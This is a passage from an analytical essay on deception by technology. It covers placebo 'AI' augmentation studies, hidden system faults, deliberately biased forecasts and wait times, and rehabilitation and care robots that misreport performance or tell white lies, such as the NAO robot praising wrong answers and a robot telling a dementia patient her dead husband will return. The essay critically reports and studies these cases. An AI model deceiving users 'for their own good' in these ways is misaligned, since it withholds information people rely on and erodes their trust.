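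High expectations could also lead people to take more risks. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, analysed data from 27 people who played a card game while wearing a cap that recorded their brain activity. The researchers told them that an AI was using the recordings to tune inaudible sounds that would sharpen their thinking, but there were no sounds. In each round, players saw 27 cards for a second, watched them shuffle too fast to follow and then turned over as many as they chose. Most cards won points, but either one or three carried a heavy loss. The more the system had raised players' expectations, the more risks they took when they thought it was on.

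The rules of the game show why this could hurt them. Suppose that 26 cards win 10 points each and one loses 250, and that the shuffle is fair. If *n* cards remain and the losing card is among them, the average gain from turning over one more is

$$\frac{10(n-1) - 250}{n}$$

This is slightly positive for the first card, zero for the second and negative after that. A player who cannot follow the cards should therefore stop after one or two, but one who believes she can track them has a reason to continue. Players in the experiment did not face these odds, because the researchers had fixed in advance which rounds would end in a loss.

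The sample was small, and players were less convinced than summaries suggest. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, reports in *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* that most players thought the system had helped them. But when Villa and colleagues asked players whether it had improved their performance, the average answer was 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint of 4. The paper counts this as positive because it compares the answers with 3.

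von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested a more familiar device. They gave 28 students the same computer mouse three times. Once it was an ordinary mouse. Another time, they said that a predictive AI was correcting its movements, and in a third round they claimed that an AI was also reading the student's heart rate and perspiration. The students clicked back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, gives the difficulty of each movement as

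$$ID = \log_2\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right)$$

where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. A target half as wide is therefore one unit, or bit, harder to hit. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a score for speed, which the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

Before they began, students rated how well they expected to do in each condition compared with the others. The average was 3.6 out of 7 for the ordinary mouse and about 5.6 for each supposed AI. They actually scored 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with the supposed predictive AI and 5.60 with the one said to read their bodies. Neither these differences nor those in errors, workload or usability ratings were statistically significant. Even so, in interviews students described the predictive version as smoother and faster, and one liked being able to make smaller hand movements. A study of 28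 people could miss a small effect, but it would probably have detected a gain close to what the students expected.

Imaginary help thus raises people's expectations more reliably than their performance. It is easier to justify in games, where people play for the experience. Kosch and colleagues cite experiments in which players found a game more immersive when they wrongly believed it was adapting to them. Where accuracy matters, imaginary help could lead people to stop checking for themselves, as TurboTax's staged checks could. None of these experiments tested that risk, but von Felten and colleagues mention one by Leffrang and Mueller in which labelling an ordinary statistical model as "AI" changed how people saw it without changing how far they followed its advice. People's opinion of a system is therefore not a reliable measure of how much they rely on it.

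### Wrong numbers and popular films

The first electronic telephone exchanges, in the 1960s, occasionally connected a call to the wrong number. Engineers could have had the system disconnect the call or play an error message, but they decided that letting it go through was less obtrusive. Adar and colleagues write that "the illusion of an infallible phone system was preserved." According to Adar, most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. His account is second-hand, since he learned about these networks as a student in the 1990s, and Pacific Standard gives no figures for how often calls were misconnected.

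If a recorded message had told the caller that the exchange had made a mistake, she would have hung up and redialled, which is what she did anyway. When the fault was rare, the deception did her little harm, though it made her think slightly worse of her own dialling. If the phone company charged her for the wrong call, she also lost the chance to ask for a refund. The stranger who answered got an unwanted call, which an error message would have prevented. The clearest benefit went to the company, because callers who blamed themselves had no reason to complain.

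Netflix has hidden failures more gently. Adar told Pacific Standard that when the servers behind its personal recommendations failed or were overloaded, the service switched to a simpler system that suggested popular films. A viewer still had something to watch, and she could do nothing about the servers. But if she had known about the problem, she might have searched for a film by name or come back to browse another day. She might also have avoided wrongly concluding that Netflix had nothing better for her tastes.

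A service that falls back on popular films deceives users if it knowingly presents them as personal recommendations. Calling the films popular is accurate, even if the page does not explain why it is showing them. An honest heading would keep the service running just as well, so the wish to avoid an interruption does not justify a false heading.

Hiding a fault is much easier to defend when the user can't do anything about it. If a film service loses its recommendations for an hour, an error message mostly just worries the viewer. But when a backup service stops copying a user's files, she needs to know at once so she can save them somewhere else. If the service shows a green tick instead, she won't know to do this and could lose the files if her laptop breaks.

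How often a fault occurs can determine whether users benefit from knowing about it. Suppose a telephone exchange misroutes one call in a thousand. A caller who knows this can only redial when it happens. If a defect makes the exchange misroute one in ten of her calls, she could report it and have the company repair it. But a system that passes off its errors as hers hides the evidence that there is a problem to report. She may dial more slowly and check her address book, neither of which will help.

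Designers therefore have to consider the worst fault that a disguise might cover, as well as the one they had in mind. An AI service could handle heavy traffic as Netflix did, by sending some questions to a weaker model. This would hardly matter to someone who wanted name suggestions for a cat. But someone asking whether two medicines are safe to take together would have no reason to wait for the stronger model or ask a pharmacist if the answer looked the same as usual.

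## Estimates that are biased on purpose

Some displays show a number that their makers expect to be wrong in one direction. A speedometer may read high, a forecast may overstate the chance of rain, and a theme park may post a longer wait than visitors will have. Unlike a button that does nothing, these displays give people real information, which they use to plan. They are the closest everyday precedents for an AI system that displays altered confidence, since a stated chance of rain is itself a statement of confidence.

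### Speedometers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), a vehicle standard from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, limits how far a speedometer may stray from the truth. The speed it shows may never be lower than the true speed. It may be higher, but by no more than a tenth of the true speed plus 4 km/h:

$$0 \le V_{\text{shown}} - V_{\text{true}} \le 0.1\,V_{\text{true}} + 4$$

At a true speed of 100 km/h, the upper limit on the error is 10 + 4 = 14 km/h, so the speedometer may show anything from 100 to 114 km/h. A perfectly accurate speedometer complies, so the rule does not require overstatement.

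The rule against reading low leads manufacturers to set speedometers high. Speedometers usually calculate speed from how fast the wheels turn, and the distance a car covers in one turn depends on its tyres, so some error is unavoidable. Suppose a manufacturer's speedometers vary by up to 3 km/h either way at 100 km/h. If it sets them to be right on average, many will read low and break the rule, but if it sets them 3 km/h high, they will show between 100 and 106 km/h and all will pass.

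The regulation does not explain why a speedometer may read high but not low, but the likely reason is that reading low has worse consequences. A driver whose speedometer reads low can break the speed limit without knowing it, while one whose speedometer reads high arrives a little later. The same regulation lets the odometer, which counts the total distance driven, err by 4% in either direction, presumably because a high reading costs the seller money when the car is sold and a low reading costs the buyer money.

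Because the upper limit on a speedometer's error is public, a driver can also use it to estimate her true speed. If her speedometer shows 100 km/h, her true speed is between about 87 and 100 km/h (the lower figure is (100 − 4)/1.1). She knows that she is not breaking a 100 km/h speed limit, but not how far below it she is. At 87 km/h, a 100-kilometre drive that she expects to take an hour takes 69 minutes. The 87 km/h figure is only a guide for a car on the road, because testers check the upper limit on the error at a few set speeds (40, 80 and 120 km/h for a car that can exceed 150), on an unladen vehicle with properly inflated tyres.

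VICE discussed what would happen if a government made cars overstate their speed to slow people down. The existing tolerance may already slow drivers slightly, but it is doubtful that this amounts to deception. Someone who knows that speedometers tend to read high has no false belief, and any driver can check hers against the GPS speed on a phone. A driver who doesn't know about the tolerance may well believe she is doing 100 when she is doing 95, as the manufacturer expects, but the maximum error is published.

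### The Weather Channel's wet bias

No rule of this kind limits the error in a rain forecast. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecast chances of rain with whether it rained at 42 places in the United States. The forecasts came from the website of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, between November 2004 and January 2006.

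When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were accurate enough to take at face value. The site overstated the chance of rain most in the warmer half of the year, when its same-day forecasts averaged 26.2% and it rained 17.6% of the time.

The best-known explanation is commercial. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes the statistician Nate Silver as saying that people forgive a forecaster when predicted rain doesn't arrive but curse him when unpredicted rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias towards rain, "we'd probably be in trouble." Electronic Design's *Weather forecasting bests economic, seismic predictions* also quotes Silver as writing that many commercial forecasts had this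 "wet bias" and that it might be the worst-kept secret in the business.

Bickel and Kim, whom Rose also guided through the forecasting process, suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's meteorologists changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than typing in percentages. Software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new words. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. If so, at least part of the bias was an unintended effect of the software. Rose's remark shows that the company had a reason to tolerate the bias, but not that someone decided to turn 5% into 20%.

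The channel did choose to avoid 50%. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the channel believed users would read an even chance as an admission of ignorance. The paper points out that a 50% forecast is informative, because rain fell on only about 22% of the days in its data. According to Silver, the channel rounded 50% to 40% or 60%. The real figure would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors.

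Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* offers a kinder explanation of the wet bias. It argues that nobody takes a 10% chance of rain seriously, so forecasters raise it to 20% to make people pay attention. That would be benevolent deception, but it is the writer's interpretation, and the trouble Rose described was for the channel. Viewers' forgiveness is also weak evidence that false alarms do them no harm. A family that cancels a picnic because of a false alarm may not blame the forecaster, but it has still missed the picnic. People may not even notice a false alarm. In *That's not what my app says*, a survey on weather apps, most participants did not count a rain forecast as inaccurate if it rained nearby.

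Bickel and colleagues' 2011 paper also remeasured the bias, using nearly 4.5 million Weather Channel forecasts for 734 places between November 2008 and October 2010. It left out same-day forecasts, where the bias had been largest, so the fairest comparison with the earlier results uses forecasts made one day ahead.

| Forecasts made one day ahead | Average stated chance | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
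| October–March, 2004–06 | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| April–September, 2004–06 | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| October–March, 2008–10 | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| April–September, 2008–10 | 22.5% | 21.8% |

The large summer bias had almost disappeared, while the small winter bias had grown. The channel now slightly understated the chance of rain three to seven days ahead. Errors in low-probability forecasts, which averages can hide, had also shrunk in at least one region. *TWC West* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) found that in California and Nevada, across all lead times, rain followed 11% of the 10% forecasts and 16% of the 20% forecasts.

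More recent evidence is limited. Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* (2026) reports a test of five services in two places over two weeks. The Weather Channel was the most accurate, and BBC Weather overestimated the amount of rain. Two weeks is too short to measure a bias in probabilities, and the test could not show whether anyone intended the error. The 5.5% figure is therefore a finding about one company some twenty years ago, though people still repeat it as a fact about weather forecasts.

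### Padded waits

Theme-park signs are the standard example of padded waiting times, and the padding is well documented at Walt Disney World in Florida. *How Posted Wait Times Compare To Your Actual Wait In Line* (Hazelton, 2015) used about 2 million pairs of posted and actual waits that Hazelton's company, TouringPlans, had collected since 2009. On average, people waited 65% of the posted time. The gap grew as posted times got longer, and people usually waited about 100 minutes when the posted time was 180.

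Other measurements also showed that posted times were too high, but by different amounts. Ryan Austin, who runs a Twitter account that tracks the queues, told the technology magazine Input that posted times were about 20% too high. TouringPlans later hired someone to ride all day at Animal Kingdom, one of the four parks, and time the queues. It reported in *Animal Kingdom's 2019 Wait Times Are More Wrong Than Usual* (2019) that overestimates there had reached historically high levels.

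It is less certain why the signs overstate the wait, but Hazelton offers several guesses. The extra time may allow for breakdowns, and visitors may be happier when a queue moves faster than they expected. A long posted wait may also send people to other rides, or discourage them from joining a queue just before the park closes. Only some of these reasons concern the visitors' own good.

In the comments on TouringPlans' *The alternate reality of Disney World's posted wait times (short, wonkish)*, people who say they have worked at Disney parks disagree about whether posted times are wrong on purpose. One writes that the posted time should always exceed the real one, with 5 to 20 minutes added in case something goes wrong. Another, who claims more than 25 years there, says that the parks never used the signs to move crowds and that staff could face discipline for posting a false time. He admits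 that employees sometimes posted false times near closing anyway, to go home on time. These anonymous accounts are unverifiable, but the closing-time practice he describes is a self-oriented deception that a visitor could easily mistake for a benevolent one.

Some of the error isn't deliberate. According to the same commenters, staff measure the queue by handing a visitor a card at the entrance and collecting it when she boards. The card shows the wait for someone who joined half an hour ago, and the queue may have changed since then, for example because a parade ended. In the article's data for one ride, the posted wait averaged 20 minutes and was off by about 8 minutes on average, in either direction. One person waited 5 minutes when the posted wait was 70, and another waited 65 when it was 30.

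Disney Tourist Blog's *Why Disney World Rides Can Have Worse Waits Than Posted Times!* (2024) argues that inflated times are usually good for visitors because they improve satisfaction. That may be true for people who join the queue, but those who see the sign and walk away never learn that the wait was shorter. They are also missing from Hazelton's data, because only people who join a queue can time it. A visitor who can spare only 40 minutes will turn back at a sign that reads 45, even though, on Hazelton's average, he would have boarded in 29.

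Padded travel times are so far more of a proposal than a documented practice. VICE describes a plea by the writer Casey Johnston, who was always late and wanted Google Maps to tell her to leave earlier than necessary. She complained that its estimates for the New York subway assumed everything would go well. If so, she mostly wanted a more accurate estimate. When a trip takes 40 minutes at best but usually takes 50, an app that shows 50 is correcting an error. It would deceive her only if it showed 60 as the usual time. It could also show her both the usual time and the time on a bad day, and let her decide how much being late matters.

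### Why one bias cannot suit everybody

People differ in how much a delay or a soaking matters to them, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who biases an estimate for other people's good. Suppose that, for one person, getting wet is 10 times as bad as carrying an umbrella. If the chance of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella at home is on average 10*p* times as bad as carrying it, so carrying it is worthwhile when *p* is above 10%.

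Suppose the true chance is 5% and the forecast shows 20%. This person carries her umbrella, giving up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, so the false figure makes her worse off by 0.5. Someone else is carrying a cello to a concert, and getting wet would mean a loss of 50 for him. His threshold is 2%, so he takes the umbrella whether the forecast shows 5% or 20%, and the bias doesn't benefit him.

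The same holds for any numbers. If carrying costs *C* and getting wet costs *L*, the threshold is *C/L*. Raising the displayed chance from *p* to *q* changes a person's decision only if her threshold lies between the two:

$$p < \frac{C}{L} < q$$

But if *C/L* is greater than *p*, the burden of carrying an umbrella outweighs the expected loss it prevents. So an exaggerated chance of rain harms everyone whose decision it changes, provided they take the forecast at face value and act sensibly on it.

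The bias can help only people who would make a bad decision if told the truth, as the Gizmodo article supposes most of us would. A second cellist might ignore any chance below 15%. Shown the true 5%, she leaves the umbrella behind and faces an expected loss of 2.5. Shown 20%, she takes it for a loss of 1 and is better off by 1.5. Her gain would equal the combined losses of three people like the first one. A forecaster who exaggerates to help her viewers therefore needs to know how many of them are like the second cellist, and there is no sign that The Weather Channel ever counted them. The forecaster could instead show 5% and add that anyone carrying something that water would ruin should take an umbrella.

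Errors in the other direction cause the same problem. The US National Weather Service generally did not display chances of 10% or less on the pages Bickel and colleagues studied, and the researchers assumed readers would take a missing figure to mean zero. This does not harm a person with a threshold of 10%, but it leaves the first cellist without his umbrella. Bickel and colleagues make a similar point about high forecasts. Rain followed 84% of The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts of 70%, and they suggest that someone planning a picnic might not care about the difference, while a utility company might.

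This objection mostly doesn't apply to speedometers because everyone on a given road has the same speed limit. Drivers differ in how much they mind arriving late, but hardly anyone is better off exceeding the limit without knowing it.

### When people learn of the bias

A well-known reply is that people who discover a bias correct for it. If a viewer knows that a 20% forecast really means about 5%, the exaggeration no longer harms her, but it doesn't make her more careful either. Hazelton notes that experienced Disney visitors already expect the posted times to be too high, and websites publish corrected times for everyone else. Bickel and colleagues say that people could use their results to recalibrate the forecasts, but that few users would know how.

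How quickly people discover a bias depends on what they can observe. A visitor with a watch can discover the padding in an afternoon, but bias in rain forecasts is much harder to detect. Over 20 days with a forecast 20% chance of rain, there should be four wet days on average if the forecasts are unbiased, and about one if they are as biased as The Weather Channel's were. But even unbiased forecasts would be followed by one wet day or none about 7% of the time, and few people keep records at all. The bias could therefore last for years, and so could the harm to people who take the forecasts at face value.

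Correction also works only if the bias is consistent. A visitor who multiplies every posted wait by 0.65 does well on average, but when the sign shows 30 minutes and the wait is 65, her correction makes the error worse. If a forecaster shows 20% both when the true chance is 5% and when it is 20%, no correction can separate the two. Some people also correct too much. A driver who has heard that speedometers read 10% high may hold hers at 110 km/h where the limit is 100. But the regulation permits an exact speedometer, so she may really be doing 110.

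A biased estimate might still work on someone who knows it is biased. Adar told VICE that a person who has asked an app to mislead her may decide to "pretend it's the truth", much as people who set a clock ten minutes fast still hurry when they look at it. This seems most likely to work when she is too rushed to correct for the bias. It also depends on her having chosen the bias. A viewer who finds out that a broadcaster has been exaggerating the rain made no such choice, so she has less reason to play along and may start to discount the high forecasts too, including the accurate ones.

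## Robots that misreport a patient's performance

A therapy robot works with one patient at a time and measures what she does, so its designers can decide how far to mislead her and check whether she benefits. Researchers have tried both understating and overstating people's performance. At Carnegie Mellon University, a robotic system displayed less force or movement than people had produced, to make them do more. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, a small humanoid robot reacted happily to some wrong answers, so people thought they were doing better than they were.

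### Making a patient do more than she thinks

People recovering from a stroke or brain injury may do less than they can. Brewer's doctoral thesis, *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment* (2006), suggests that the reasons include habit, low confidence and fear of failure.

VICE gives the example of a robot that exercises the arm. A man who moved his arm 10 degrees yesterday reaches 10 again today, but the robot reports 9. He knows he can do 10, so he pushes on to 11. Brewer's system applied the same principle to the hand and fingers. A person pressed or moved a finger while a screen showed her performance, and the software gradually raised the force or distance needed to produce the same picture.

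Small increases add up quickly. Suppose that a force of *F*₀ fills a bar on the screen up to a target line, and that the software raises the required force by a share *s* at each step. After *n* steps, filling the same bar takes

$$F_n = F_0(1 + s)^n$$

If the first target is 2 newtons, about the weight of a large apple, ten steps of 5% raise it to 3.26 newtons. The patient is then pressing 63% harder, but the bar looks the same as it did at the start. (The step size is invented.)

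A patient who notices the distortion may dismiss the screen as unreliable, so the researchers measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in force or position that a person can reliably perceive. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation* gives the averages for younger and older people, and *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* (Brewer, Fagan and colleagues, 2005) gives the values for one person with a motor impairment. The team then distorted the display gradually to see how much more force people would produce. *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004) gives the increases for the older people and a motor-impaired participant.

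| Who took part | Just noticeable difference in force | Just noticeable difference in position | Increase in force under gradual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 18–35 | 19.7% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Older people (61–81 in the perception test) | 31.0% | 16.1% | 72.5% |
| One motor-impaired person | 46.0% | 45.0% | 97.7% |

The force increased so gradually that neither the younger nor the older people detected the distortion, even though the increases were much larger than the just noticeable differences. Matsuoka, Allin and Klatzky (2002), in *The Tolerance for Visual Feedback Distortions in a Virtual Environment*, report an earlier experiment in which people could not reliably detect an inaccurate display until the distortion reached 36%.

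Older people noticed the misreporting less than younger people did, and the motor-impaired person noticed it least. Like the Düsseldorf bus stop, this deception seems to work best on people whose impairments make it harder for them to detect.

However, the distortion may not have to be secret. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006), in *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment*, found that people's movements still changed when the researchers warned them that the display might be distorted. This is probably the most useful result for defending the method, because it suggests that a patient could agree to some deception in advance and it could still work. The changes also persisted when the screen suddenly stopped showing feedback, so people's sense of what the target felt like had shifted with the display, and they were not just following a bar on the screen.

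The display even changed how hard people thought they were working. In the 2005 experiments, the force shown on the screen accounted for 99% of the variation in a person's effort ratings, including when the screen was wrong. A patient could therefore press harder without feeling that she was. This might make therapy more bearable, but people also rely partly on a feeling of effort to know when to rest. A therapist using this method would need to base a safe limit on the real force, since the patient might not notice that she was overdoing it.

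### Three patients and an honest alternative

There is much less evidence that the distortion improves therapy than that it changes what people do in a single session. Brewer tested the system in a six-week programme with three patients who had long-term impairments from stroke or traumatic brain injury. All three did better than predicted from their assessment at the start of each session, and their hand function improved over the programme. The Robotics Institute also describes a brain-injury patient who did not detect a distortion of up to 92% and whose maximum force and range of motion increased significantly.

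Brewer's programme gave each patient either distorted feedback or "visual progression", which was accurate feedback presented to emphasise and encourage gradual improvement. All three patients improved, but with so few it is impossible to separate the effect of the deception from that of honest encouragement, or either from the effect of six weeks of exercise. Robotic therapy had already improved strength and movement in people with chronic stroke without any distortion.

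*Initial Therapeutic Results of Visual Feedback Manipulation in Robotic Rehabilitation*, by Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, describes the same small trial. It found that patients performed below their real ability at the start of a session, so their initial performance was a poor guide to how hard the exercises should be. This finding supports the honest approach, because a therapist can set a harder target and tell the patient that people can usually do more than their first attempt suggests.

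In *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*, Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky (2007) refer to a "long-term increase" in patients' force and range of motion, but they do not say how long they followed the patients, so it is unclear how long the gains lasted. They argue that disabled people may keep the benefit because they have learned to use different muscles and the new movements help them in daily life. In able-bodied people, the effects of such training tend to wear off.

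The experiment in the 2007 paper was less successful. Fifty-one able-bodied people practised pinching with the index finger and thumb, following a line that moved up and down a screen. For some of them, the display exaggerated the error of one or both fingers by 20%. Nobody noticed. The exaggeration seemed to draw people's attention to whichever finger looked worse, but by the end they were no more accurate than people who had seen their true errors. Matsuoka and colleagues suggest that the earlier method, which raised a target instead of exaggerating an error, might have worked better.

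Later writers have described the work on patients more confidently than three cases justify. *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait*, for example, cites Brewer and colleagues as showing "a considerable physical gain" from distorted feedback.

The abstracts of the thesis and the papers on these patients do not mention what the patients were told afterwards. A patient who believes she is pressing only as hard as she did last week, when she is pressing much harder, may go home with too low an opinion of her hand and avoid using it. Telling her the truth would correct that, and unlike most people who learn of a deception, she would find out that she had done better than she thought. But if she needs more therapy, she may no longer believe what the screen shows. VICE raises this problem but presents the arm robot as "so clear-cut" a case that hardly anyone could object, though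 the case is less clear if honest feedback works just as well.

### Happy reactions to wrong answers

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin tested a deception that made people's performance look better than it was. They recruited 34 people aged 58 to 95, of whom 30 had never interacted with a robot. The participants sorted six kinds of pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease, while doing a memory test. They listened to a recording of letters that stopped without warning, then had to name the third letter from the end. After "L K H C Q T R", for example, the answer was Q. Each round had ten of these questions.

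Each participant did one round with a small humanoid robot called NAO and one with a screen. NAO made a happy gesture after a right answer and a sad one after a wrong answer, while the screen turned green or red. Half of the participants got accurate feedback throughout. For the other half, once a person had made more than two mistakes, the robot or screen sometimes responded to a wrong answer as if it were right. The robot did this one to three times per person, 1.93 times on average.

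After each round, participants rated their workload on six scales. The deceived group gave lower average ratings on all six, and three of the differences were statistically significant: frustration (p = 0.044), time pressure (p = 0.009) and effort (p = 0.006). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the deception had no effect. The usual threshold is 0.05, but six comparisons make it more likely that at least one result falls below it by chance. A strict correction divides the threshold by six, to about 0.008, and only the difference in effort remains significant. Lower frustration is the clearest benefit to the participants, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the three.

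The deception did not improve participants' memory. Deceived participants answered an average of 5.33 questions correctly, compared with 6.6 for the others. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.5).

That p-value is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. If each group had 17 people, the reported averages and spread of scores give a p-value below 0.03 on a standard t-test, whether the spread figures are variances, as the paper labels them, or standard deviations, as they appear to be. Unless the averages or the spread figures are wrong, the deceived group did significantly worse. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that the robot's false reactions helped people remember, and some reason to suspect that they made people remember less.

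### More engaged, or trying less?

Shim and Arkin suggest that deceived participants gave lower ratings because they were more motivated to engage with the task and finish it quickly. This is possible, since people absorbed in a task may not notice how hard they are working. But the effort question was "How hard did you work to accomplish your level of performance?", and the simplest explanation for a lower answer is that people worked less hard. The memory scores fit this explanation better than greater engagement. Sorting times and the number of misplaced pills would help decide between the two explanations, but Shim and Arkin report neither.

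In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) note that patients sometimes try less when a robot helps them move, and that researchers suspect this makes therapy less effective. A robot's happy gesture gives no physical help, but it can remove a reason to concentrate, because someone who thinks she got the last answer right has no reason to change how she listens to the next list of letters.

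The ratings may also be a poor measure of how hard people actually worked. In Brewer and colleagues' experiments, people judged their effort almost entirely by what the screen showed. Shim and Arkin's participants may likewise have concluded from the robot's happy reactions that the questions were easy. If so, they could have tried just as hard as the other group and still given lower ratings.

The promised payment may also explain some of the difference in frustration. Shim and Arkin told participants that they would earn $15 if they sorted the pills within 10 minutes and missed at most one memory question, $10 if they took up to 15 minutes and missed fewer than three, and $5 otherwise. Everyone actually received the full amount. A participant who got honest feedback and saw a third sad gesture would have concluded that her pay had fallen to $5. The false reactions began at about the same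 point, so participants who saw them may have thought they would still get $10. A patient doing memory exercises at home has no such payment to lose, so the deception might not make her less frustrated.

The deception also changed the feedback less than it might seem. Deceived people made 4.66 mistakes on average, and the robot disguised 1.93 of them, so they saw about 2.7 sad reactions each. People who got honest feedback made 3.4 mistakes on average and saw about as many sad reactions. If these averages are right, the groups differed by less than one sad reaction per person, which is a small difference to explain three significant results.

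The two robots create different risks because one understates a patient's performance and the other overstates it. A patient who presses harder because of a false display at least gets the exercise. A person who gets a false happy reaction may be less frustrated, but she loses the information she needs to correct her mistake. In this experiment, the only consequence was a missed letter in a memory test. If the robot had reacted the same way when she put a pill in the wrong compartment, she could have taken the wrong medicine.

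People may also believe a robot more readily than a screen. Across both groups, participants rated the robot's feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's (4.42 out of 5 compared with 4.02), more helpful and more noticeable. One participant wrote of "wanting to please the robot", but had not felt this with the monitor. These reactions could make a robot a better coach, but they would also make its false feedback harder to doubt.

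### What the participants thought of robots that deceive

Shim and Arkin then asked participants to rate their agreement with several statements about robot deception from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.24 for "A robot can hide/misrepresent information if it can help humans," 3.0 for the statement that a robot should always be honest, and 3.38 for one that allowed deception in "an appropriate situation."

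An average of 3 can mean that people were undecided, which is how Shim and Arkin read these answers, or that they disagreed with each other. If half of a group strongly agreed that robots should always be honest and half strongly disagreed, the average would also be 3. The answers varied by about a point either way, so there was probably some real disagreement.

Acceptance rose slightly when the statements named a setting: search and rescue, education, medicine, sport and entertainment, or everyday life. Shim and Arkin conclude that people can accept deception when its context is specific and appropriate. But the new statements also included a promise that the robot would use deception "strictly" and "only to benefit humans". People may have been responding to this promise as much as to the setting. A real patient could not rely on that promise, because she would have to trust someone else's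 judgment about what benefited her.

The paper does not report that anyone told the deceived participants about the false feedback, before or after they answered these questions. If nobody did, they were judging robot deception without knowing that they had just experienced it. Their answers would have been more informative if they had known, because they could have said whether feeling less frustrated was worth being misled about their memory.

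### How little research has tested deception meant to help

*Deception in HRI and its Implications*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reviews human-robot interaction (HRI) experiments on how people respond to deceptive robots. Their searches, which ended in March 2024, produced 439 records, including duplicates. Sixteen studies, with 2,663 participants in total, met their criteria. More than half of them, 1,565 people, took part in a single study of how robots justify their decisions.

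Only six of the 16 studies included deception that the reviewers classed as other-oriented. Judging by the sample sizes in the review, these six had about 350 participants in total. Two of the six are doubtful cases. In one, a robot gave contradictory signals about its feelings and the researchers measured donations for the robot, so it is hard to see how the deception was supposed to benefit the people deceived. In the other, a robot referee secretly evened out the wins in a whack-a-mole game, which may please a player who keeps losing but takes wins away from someone else.

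Brewer's system is not among the 16, probably because the reviewers included only studies that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive, and Brewer and colleagues wrote of "distortion" instead. So the review leaves out one of the few attempts to show that deceiving patients benefits them physically.

Esposito and colleagues did not combine the studies' results in a meta-analysis to estimate the size of an effect, because the studies measured outcomes that were too different. These included trust, suspicion, emotional attachment, workload, donations and exercise, and even studies of the same outcome often defined it differently. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

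The best evidence of a practical benefit among the six comes from Winkle and colleagues (2021), who used a robot to encourage exercise. One version claimed to be pleased and excited about working with the person, and another claimed to share the person's preferences, such as exercising alone or with others. People voluntarily did more repetitions with these robots than with one that did not socialise at all. Counting repetitions is more useful than a questionnaire, but the comparison does not show that the false claims caused the difference. A robot that chatted about the exercise without pretending to have feelings might have worked just as well.

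The review's conclusion is more favourable than its results. It states that deception such as "exaggerated praise or altered feedback" led people to put in more effort or persist longer. Winkle and colleagues' results somewhat support this, but Shim and Arkin's do not, because their participants reported less effort and scored no better. The review still suggests that rehabilitation robots might exaggerate praise to keep patients motivated. That seems premature because the evidence includes no trial in which false praise improved a patient's recovery.

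There is also little evidence about what happens when a patient finds out. In the whack-a-mole game, learning that the robot had lied did not make people less willing to play again. But in a driving simulation by Rogers and colleagues (2023), people trusted a robotic assistant less after discovering that it had lied about police on the road, whatever apology it gave. A rehabilitation patient seems more like the driver than the player, because she uses the robot's reports to decide how hard she can safely push herself. She also sees the same display week after week, so she has more chances to discover the deception, and the rest of her treatment could suffer if she stops believing the display.

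## Robots that tell white lies

Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to use an honest answer, unlike a rehabilitation patient who can use an honest report of her progress. Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her household robot when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago, but Maria's illness keeps her from remembering his death. The robot tells her he will be home soon.

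Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) invented Maria for *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, to find out what people think of robots that deceive. But families and care staff often hear questions like hers, and they disagree about how to answer.

The argument for lying is that kindness sometimes matters more than honesty. Rosero and colleagues treat sparing Maria pain as a superseding norm, an idea borrowed from Isaac and Bridewell for a norm strong enough to override the standing norm of honesty. They give the everyday example of complimenting a depressed friend on a new haircut. Unlike the friend, who can look in a mirror, Maria has no easy way to check what the robot tells her.

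### What the robot could say

The robot could tell Maria that her husband, Steven, is dead. Early in the disease, when she might remember the answer, this could well be right, since it lets her grieve and respects her right to know about her own marriage. In the late stage, she may hear it as news every time she asks, which could be five times a day, and her sadness may outlast her memory of its cause. She may not trust the answer either, because she is sure that Steven is alive and may decide that the robot is cruel or broken.

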